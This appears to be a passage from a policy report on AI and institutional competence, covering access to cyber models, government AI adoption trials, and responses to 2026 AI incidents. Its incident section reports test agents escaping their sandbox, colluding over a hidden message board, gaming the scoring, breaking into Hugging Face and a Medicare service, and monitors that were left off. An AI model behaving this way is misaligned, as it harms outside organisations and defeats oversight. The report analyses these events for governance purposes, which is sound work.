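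Biological attackers face physical obstacles too, because they need laboratories and materials. Companies that sell genetic material can refuse suspicious orders, a defence with no real equivalent in computing. Better screening of orders could work within weeks, so early access would probably help there soonest.

### Leaks, favourites and those left out

Every new recipient is another place where a model could leak or an insider could misuse it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts how Anthropic exposed a draft announcement of Mythos through a misconfigured website system. That leak exposed only text, but ordinary mistakes like it could expose much more. A model withheld from the public can also still do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company during a test in July 2026.

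Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the model's results instead of the model. A user of Claude Security gets a list of flaws and suggested patches from Mythos but can't ask the model to attack anything. OpenAI likewise puts its cyber models into products that security firms already sell (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Sharing only the results also suits organisations with little expertise, because they only have to approve the patches.

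Another worry is favouritism. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their rivals had to compete without the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders have the best tools. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they choose fairly. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy has a decent justification, since attackers could use a list of recipients to pick targets, but an independent body could check the choices without publishing them. Anthropic has suggested that such a body might eventually run this kind of work.

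Giving priority to the organisations that most people depend on makes sense when places are limited, and it also helps some people who never get access. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi benefits as soon as it installs the update. But the clinic gains nothing if its version of Windows is too old to receive updates, or if its patient records run on local software that no partner has scanned. OpenAI's subsidies and Anthropic's lowest tier are open to some smaller organisations, but those organisations still have to know about the programme, apply and spare someone to deal with the results.

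Defenders outside the United States also depend on American policy. Red Hot Cyber reports that Anthropic suspended all Glasswing partners' access to Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the US government issued an export-control directive. Anthropic later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. An electricity company abroad that had reorganised its security around the model would have lost access immediately. It could keep an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, as a backup, but that model would be months behind and attackers could use it too.

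## Public institutions as users of frontier AI

American agencies can lose access too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reports that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Ministries, legislatures, courts and regulators would have to act on much of the advice that aligned AI might give, but some of them have no such model yet and are still deciding which chatbots their staff may use.

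### Testing a model and working with it

Some public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, get frontier models only to test how dangerous they are. This testing helps a government notice a problem, but an official who has to draft a law in response may not be allowed to use the same model.

Outside evaluators have gained more access to frontier models. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for government and industry to evaluate these models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But companies can leave voluntary arrangements, and people outside the process may not learn what the testers found. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in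 *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new White House process were still confidential.

### What officials may use

In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. They suggested that governments loosen their rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies and start training staff early.

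In the United States, access has become much easier. By May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available through a version of ChatGPT that had already passed the government's security review for cloud services. In October, Anthropic agreed to give federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount, including on versions for sensitive but unclassified work. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* adds that about 500 government organisations now use Claude, though this is Anthropic's own figure and nobody has independently verified it.

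Other institutions restrict which AI tools their staff can use. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) relays an NPR report that US Senate staff are allowed to use three chat tools for official work but not AI agents, which can search drives or read email by themselves. The rule protects confidential files, but it also limits what the Senate can do. For example, a committee investigating an agency might receive a million pages of documents, far more than its staff could paste into a chat window.

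On 26 October 2026, the offices that serve Sweden's prime minister and ministries blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Gulf News' *Sweden bans direct access to ChatGPT and Claude on government work computers* reports that staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot, and that some can use ChatGPT and Claude through a platform the government controls. Officials worried that employees were putting sensitive information into services with no data protection agreement.

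Many public workers start using AI before their employers have approved it. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in ten countries in March 2025. In the seven EU countries, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The participants came from an online survey site, so they probably use more technology than their colleagues. Still, a large gap between use and adoption would mean that AI already influences official documents without leaving a record for auditors to check.

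### When a government and its supplier fall out

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, after a months-long dispute, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk.

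The courts then disagreed. In March, a judge in California blocked the president's order, and the government's purchasing agency restored Claude to its AI platform. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold one of the Pentagon's two designations. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson confirming that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products, even though another part of the government has negotiated a discount on Claude.

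Civilian agencies had a second interruption in June, when Anthropic responded to the export-control directive by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer, not just Glasswing's partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days after imposing them. An office could wait that long to summarise letters, but not to manage a crisis.

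Anthropic's two exceptions resemble the refusals that Davidson and colleagues recommend as protection against AI-enabled coups. But a single company's contract offers weak protection, since a government can turn to other suppliers. Elected governments can also fairly object to a private company deciding which lawful policies they may carry out. A legislature could solve both problems by writing the limits into law, where they would bind every supplier and department.

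### What the trials measured

In the largest published trial, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, from September to December 2024. The government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* lists the departments that took part. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* presents as almost two working weeks a year. But the trial had no formal comparison group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

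*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users at the Department for Work and Pensions with 2,535 colleagues who didn't have a licence. After adjusting for differences such as grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is a better design, but the staff still reported their own times, and most of the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues.

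In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 4.0 | 2.5 | 12.6 | 41.6 |
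| Writing emails | 4.3 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Making slides | 1.5 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25.0 | 20.6 |

Eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the Excel result contradicts the diaries, in which staff reported that Copilot saved them an average of 0.6 hours on each data analysis task. The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Legal and policy staff, whose work is closest to advising ministers, found Copilot less useful than staff in human resources or communications did.

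A randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland found a similar pattern. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, gave a tool based on GPT-4o to some of the 143 staff who took part. On questions about insurers' reports, staff with the tool scored 17% higher and took 33 minutes instead of 50. On questions about a large dataset, they scored 12% lower and were no faster.

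The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of a report, and it did badly when staff had to combine information from several. Giving policy advice is usually more like combining information from several sections. Staff who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test gained most on the documents, as the weaker workers did in the call-centre study. Some of that gain may have been luck, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next anyway.

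All these trials used models now about two years old, and newer ones may handle spreadsheets much better. But a better model won't by itself turn saved minutes into better services. British public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, despite digital reform.

### Whether decisions got better

Studies of judges and caseworkers come closer to measuring decisions, though the best known tested older tools that predict a single outcome. In a Wisconsin county, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a computer's assessment of the defendant before deciding on bail. The assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions overall.

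Child-protection workers seem to have benefited more from such a tool. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether workers in an American county saw an estimate of each child's risk when they decided which reports to investigate. Grimon and Mills estimated that access to the tool reduced later hospital treatment for children's injuries by roughly 30%. That matters far more than 19 minutes a day, if it holds up elsewhere.

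There is very little evidence on whether generative AI improves policy. The British and Irish trials measured time, satisfaction and the quality of short pieces of work, but none of them tracked the consequences of decisions. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (Tiloka de Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial in Sri Lanka that will test whether an AI platform gets economic officials to use more evidence. Even a good result would not show whether the policies worked. Governments could learn more by giving the tool to randomly chosen local offices and checking years later whether those offices were more likely than others to have met their budgets or cut waiting lists.

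### How long adoption takes

Dated events give a rough measure of the adoption lag. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, and Microsoft began selling Copilot to large organisations that November.

| Institution | First available | Milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Had access by 23 June 2026 | 2 weeks at most |
| US agencies with approved ChatGPT | GPT-5.6, around June 2026 | Available in August 2026 | About 1–2 months |
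| UK work and pensions department | Copilot, November 2023 | Trial began in October 2024 | 11 months |
| Same department | Copilot, November 2023 | Free version for all staff, April 2025 | 17 months |
| US Senate | ChatGPT Enterprise, August 2023 | Approved for official work, March 2026 | About 30 months |

The British figure of 17 months is generous, because the free version can't search the department's own files. The GPT-5.6 date is approximate and is based on a measurement that METR published in June of one of the models.

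The first approval seems to take much longer than later ones. Once a government has approved a service, the supplier can add a new model within weeks, and Microsoft can replace the model behind Copilot without a new contract. The 12-month lag in the earlier timing calculation was therefore too short for an institution with no AI service yet and too long for one that only needs a newer model. Governments could save a lot of time by approving secure services before they urgently need them.

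Approval doesn't guarantee wide use. In the business department's pilot, 64% of licence holders used Copilot in an average week, and the average user took about one action with it per working day. Esnaashari and colleagues found that more than 70% of the generative AI users they surveyed wrote emails with it, while direct work with the public was among the least common uses.

Public bodies probably trail large firms in adopting AI, but not small ones. In Eurostat's survey for 2024, 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 41% of those with 250 or more. Among European public workers, 19% reported that their organisation had adopted it, which falls between the two figures. Public bodies tend to be large, so large firms are the closer comparison. The surveys used different questions and different kinds of respondents, so the figures support only a rough ranking.

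Training may help governments adopt AI sooner. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) argues from two Brazilian cases that lack of training holds governments back more than anything else. In the British business department, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot, while the same amount of departmental training made no clear difference. This may be because keen users practised more, but time to experiment is easy to provide.

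### Access beyond the executive

An intelligence agency that answers to the president had a frontier model within two weeks, while staff of the Senate, which helps to oversee that agency, waited about two and a half years for chat tools. This imbalance would be a problem if AI becomes as useful as its supporters expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that it may become difficult to hold a small group accountable if only that group has superintelligent assistance. Anthropic's October deal offers Congress and the federal courts a discount on existing products, but not earlier access to new ones.

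Courts and regulators have a similar claim. A regulator that reviews a company's safety plan will face lawyers and engineers who use the newest models, so it should have those models early enough to learn their weaknesses. Courts and regulators should also hold their own contracts for the models. If judges used a platform run by a ministry, the ministry could see what they were asking about in cases where the government was a party.

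Early access could also entrench whoever is in office. A governing party might use its officials' AI to plan laws and anticipate attacks, while the opposition paid for ordinary subscriptions. Britain has given opposition parties public money for their parliamentary work since 1975. A legislature could similarly give every party equal access to AI.

Poorer countries can be quick to adopt AI. South Africa had the highest use in the ten-country survey, at 84% for generative AI, and just over half of its respondents said their organisation had adopted AI. But 52% of the South African sample was under 30, compared with 12% in Britain, so age may explain part of the difference. Poorer governments are in a weak position if a supplier cuts them off. The June export order applied to all foreigners, including officials of friendly governments.

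A free open-weight model from China avoids that problem but raises others. *Homeland Security just BANNED this popular AI from the government* (2026), from the conservative American outlet The Blaze, reports that the US has ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, partly because user data could reach the Chinese government. Running the model on local computers would largely solve that, but it wouldn't rule out hidden flaws in the model, which the order also cited. Few small countries could afford their own team to test models and run a backup, but several could share one.

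Any supplier's choices also shape the advice its model gives. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an assistant could help a politician pursue narrow self-interest, or refuse and help only with aims that benefit society. The company has to decide which aims those are. Its conflict of interest is greatest when a regulator asks a model how strictly to regulate the model's own developer. Regulators could check for bias by asking the same question with the companies' names swapped, or by asking rival companies' models, though rivals may share an interest in light regulation.

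Officials have noticed some of these risks themselves. *Evaluation findings*, the Digital Transformation Agency's report on an Australian trial with more than 2,000 participants, records that staff worried about becoming locked in to one supplier and losing deep knowledge of their subjects. One said it is "difficult to account for a bias that you are yet to identify". Loss of knowledge would strengthen the circularity objection over time, because officials who no longer know their subject can't judge the advice they get. Departments could guard against this by having staff do some important work without AI each year and comparing the results, which would also prepare them for the next interruption.

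## How laboratories and governments responded to AI incidents in 2026

Trials in ministries studied how officials use AI for routine work. The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how companies and governments responded when something went wrong, at a time when most of them had capable AI to help. The warnings were unusually clear because AI agents had broken into real organisations and left detailed records of how they did it.

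### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But many had impossible tasks, and the agents found a way to exchange messages, began looking for ways to cheat, and on 11 July started breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

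OpenAI missed several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal server. The people who repaired it didn't know about the message board, so testing resumed.

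Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Pauses and pledges

Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Meta also reported that a model had hacked a real system during testing.

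On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

People in the industry then began to argue about how fast it should move as a whole. Employees made their case in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed admitting outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to do, as well as coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The last two steps needed the consent of rivals and governments. President Trump had rejected guardrails by 14 September, saying the only one AI needed was a strong,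 smart president.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got out of its restricted environment again, this time during training, and contacted an outside chatbot. Within five days, OpenAI announced a much wider pause, which covered most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The United States and China announced an agreement on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The commitments are nearly identical, though the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The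 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord had few deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

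### Laws written before the incidents

The main laws that bind AI companies predate the incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe.

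The European Commission gained the power on 2 August to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules mainly cover models on the European market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a research model used only inside a company, like the one mostly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In July, the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

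California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices, which nobody can do under the accord, but the case may take years.

### How long the responses took

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees a message board, late May | Break-in begins, 11 July | About 45 |
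| Monitoring alarm, 27 June | Break-in begins, 11 July | 14 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI admits responsibility, 21 July | 10 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI announces its first training pause, 18 August | 38 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | US–China agreement, 25 September | 76 |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | White House accord, 29 September | 80 |
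| Break-in begins, 11 July | Deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December | 173 |

OpenAI's response was much slower in a less well-known case. According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on 18 June and entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. It also wrote files to an internal server, though nobody is known to have lost personal information. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

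OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to notice the incident and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it noticed. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have shortened only the second delay. Even if OpenAI had complied with such a rule, Australia would have waited at least 47 days, so reporting deadlines need to be paired with monitoring rules.

### Notice, judge, agree, act

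Some people at OpenAI noticed the danger early, but they didn't get the information to those who needed it. The public depended on what companies chose to reveal. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had targeted a wiki, only after Reuters had written about it (Fortune, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. No court has tested these claims, and most of the 80 incidents may have been minor.

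OpenAI's worst failures before the break-in were failures of judgement. The alarm on 27 June reached staff who could have stopped the test. A week later, OpenAI correctly treated the server failure as a security problem but missed the reason for it. It finished rebuilding the server on 8 July, and the agents had a new message board the same day. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment.

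Outsiders could judge only part of the record, because OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether its remedies would help. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, and The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. Experts also drew different lessons from the attack. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Both could be right about the attack itself, since a serious failure of control need not lead to extinction.

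Governments and companies agreed on measures that required little sacrifice. A channel for reporting incidents doesn't slow either country down, and an audit doesn't stop a company from training its next model. They did not agree to slow down, which would have put anyone whose rivals kept going at a disadvantage, as in the race models.

OpenAI acted fastest on its own systems. In August it announced that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that alert was among the most severe, OpenAI broke its own rule less than a month after publishing it.

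### Where AI helped

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the attack, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face then used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face first sent the records to commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Platformer reports that frustration over the episode led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Wider early access for defenders might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack.

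AI also made the outside investigation possible. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could have read that much in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents often accepted the attacking agents' own view of events, and they made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

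GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A competitor's model would have been a better choice if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

OpenAI claims that its current AI monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Staff might also have dismissed an earlier alert, as they did on 27 June. More importantly, OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs but hadn't turned them on for these tests. It failed to use the excellent AI help it had where the danger was greatest, which is what the circularity objection predicts.

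No public evidence has emerged that AI advice changed political decisions about the accord, the US–China dialogue or the new laws, although officials may well have used chatbots to draft documents or prepare for meetings without recording it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes AI-generated summaries in its incident monitor, including one in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). These may help officials keep track of events. The main dispute was over whether a slower pace was worth the risk of losing ground to China. This was partly a question of values, so better analysis might not have settled it.

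### Quick response or empty promises

A hopeful reader can point out that OpenAI gave up weeks of training during an expensive race and published embarrassing details of its mistakes. The two governments agreed on an incident channel 76 days after the break-in began, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a hotline. Because the damage was limited, it may have been reasonable to start with modest measures and tighten them later. Governments took this approach with the ozone treaty, although its limits were binding from the start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

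The less hopeful reading is that nobody has to keep these promises. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies will only "aim" to have their boards review compliance by the end of January. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the accord could achieve little if each company picks a lenient auditor. It is also much easier to agree to talk than to agree on a limit that inspectors can check.

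The less hopeful reading fits the governments' record better so far, but the companies did more than make promises. If the auditors publish serious criticism in 2027 and a company delays a model because of it, the accord will look much better.

It is hard to generalise from one year, and there was no similar country without advanced AI for comparison. AI may have sped up the response by helping with the investigations, but it also caused the incidents. If OpenAI's agents had reliably done what it wanted, they would have reported that their tasks were impossible, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. But intent-aligned AI might have led to incidents that were harder for institutions to handle, such as an attack that somebody had ordered.

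## Indicators that AI is raising civilizational competence

Repeating the same measurements over several years might show whether AI is making societies more competent, but one year of incidents can't. The hope that it is would be fulfilled if institutions got better at noticing, judging, agreeing and acting, if they improved faster than their problems grew, and if those with more AI help improved more than those with less. Badly run institutions would also have to improve, or the circularity objection would still hold.

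### Eight indicators

Disease outbreaks are a good test of how well governments notice problems because they happen often and in every country. The 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete its early response. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving towards it. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that officials in Thailand met each part of the target in 73% to 85% of outbreaks but met all three parts in only 50%, so reporting each part separately can hide how many outbreaks are handled late.

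Noticing an outbreak doesn't guarantee a quick response. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* covers 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. Countries detected 73% of them on time but completed the early response on time for only 39%.

Weather services keep some of the best records of official judgement. In the United States, the National Hurricane Center publishes its forecast errors back to 1970. It compares its forecasts with a simple model that uses a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but ignores the present state of the atmosphere:

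**skill = 100 × (simple model's error − official error) ÷ simple model's error**

*National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives a skill of 72% for official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks 48 hours ahead in 2025, the first season in which the Center's forecasters used AI models in real time. A skill of 72% means that if the simple model misses by 100 miles, the official forecast misses by 28. A hurricane's path is much easier to score than a rival government's intentions, so skill at forecasting storm tracks is only a proxy for the kinds of judgement that matter most in the AI transition.

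Agreement is harder to measure. The share of proposed Community Notes that X shows is a rough measure of agreement on facts, since a note needs support from people who usually disagree. For agreement between states, the natural measure is the time from the first talks about limiting AI to the first inspection, but no states have agreed to inspections yet.

Software repairs show how fast organisations act on a clear warning. A government list records flaws that attackers have already used, and the American telecoms company Verizon studies each year how organisations deal with them. SecurityWeek reports that Verizon found organisations fully patched 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and that the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. Meanwhile, attackers became faster. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports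 that the average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, which means that attacks now tend to begin before a patch exists. That average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, so most flaws are less urgent.

One proxy for adoption lag is the time a cloud service takes to pass FedRAMP, the US government's security review. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives an official estimate of about five weeks, down from more than a year. A proxy for acting on advice is the share of recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that federal agencies carry out. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* puts this share at 77% for fiscal year 2025. No standard data series measures how quickly governments reverse failed policies, partly because they rarely announce when they realised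 a policy had failed.

| Ability | Indicator and definition | Data source | Latest value | Direction if AI helps | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Timely outbreak control: share of outbreaks that meet all three 7-1-7 targets | Thai study of 7-1-7 | 50%, January 2024 to June 2025 | Up | Incomplete records |
| Judge | Forecast skill: how far official 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts beat a simple model | Cangialosi and colleagues | 72% in 2025 | Up | Better satellites and conventional models |
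| Agree | Shared facts: share of proposed Community Notes that X shows | R Street Institute | 18.0% of AI notes, 8.9% of human notes, by March 2026 | Up | X can change its rules, and writers can pick easy posts |
| Agree | Verified agreement: time from first talks on AI limits to first inspection | No series | No such agreement yet | Down | Governments may sign only easy agreements |
| Act | Repair: median time to patch flaws that attackers have used, and share patched | SecurityWeek, from Verizon | 43 days and 26% in 2025; average time to exploit is below zero | Time down, share up | Number and difficulty of flaws |
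| Act | Adoption lag: time for a cloud service to pass FedRAMP | Nextgov | About 5 weeks, August 2025 | Down | Simpler rules |
| Act | Advice followed: share of audit recommendations that agencies carry out within five years | GAO | 77% in fiscal year 2025 | Up | Auditors may ask for easier changes |
| Act | Policy reversal: time from an official finding of failure to repeal or repair | No standard series | None | Down | Changes of government |

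Most of these values predate Project Glasswing and the wider government access of 2026, so they are useful mainly as baselines for later comparisons.

### Why governance indices are too slow

The World Bank already publishes the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score more than 200 economies on six aspects of government, such as effectiveness and control of corruption. The scores combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, compared the scores for 2004 and 2024. On average across the six aspects, about 7% of economies had clearly improved and about 6% had clearly declined. Scores for the other 87% or so had not changed by more than the margin of error. A real improvement from two or three years of AI help would therefore probably not show up in these scores.

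The scores move slowly partly because some sources publish only every few years, and the Bank reuses their old values in between. The scores also rest on perceptions, so experts might rate a government higher because it has announced an impressive AI programme, or lower because of a recent scandal.

Jiang and colleagues have good reasons for using perceptions. Surveys can detect corruption that leaves no paper trail, and a government can't easily raise its score just by changing the laws that an index tracks. But Jiang and colleagues write that the indicators are not designed to evaluate specific reforms, and the World Bank itself warns that the indicators are often too coarse to guide such reforms.

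Scoring countries one at a time also misses much of the coordination problem. Two well-run governments could race each other to build dangerous AI and keep their high scores.

### Use and better decisions

Suppliers and ministries like to count licences, queries and hours saved because these figures are easy to collect. They are evidence that people use AI, but people can use it constantly without making better decisions. Counts of approvals are even weaker evidence of better decisions. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, celebrated 114 authorisations by July of fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as in the whole previous year. An authorisation only allows agencies to use a service, and someone must still use it to make a better decision on an important question.

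Hurricane forecasting can help show how well an institution uses AI, because anyone can compare the official forecasts with those of the best AI model. In 2025, Google DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts made 12 to 72 hours ahead. In preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026, it also outperformed the official forecasts across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

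A small gap may be sensible, because the Center also tries to avoid large changes from one forecast to the next. A mayor planning an evacuation needs a stable forecast. But if the gap widened for several years, it would suggest that AI was improving faster than the Center's use of it.

People care most about deaths and damage, but a few terrible storms can dominate those figures for a decade. Measures of decision quality, such as forecast skill or the share of serious flaws repaired, are a reasonable compromise because they respond within a year or two and are still fairly directly connected to whether people are safer.

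### How people game targets

A measure often becomes less reliable once people's careers depend on it. The easiest way to game it is to leave out the hard cases. Suppose an agency has five security flaws in its computers, which take 10, 20, 60, 90 and 120 days to repair, a median of 60. If the agency gives up on the two slowest, the median for the flaws it repairs falls to 20 days, even though its computers are less safe.

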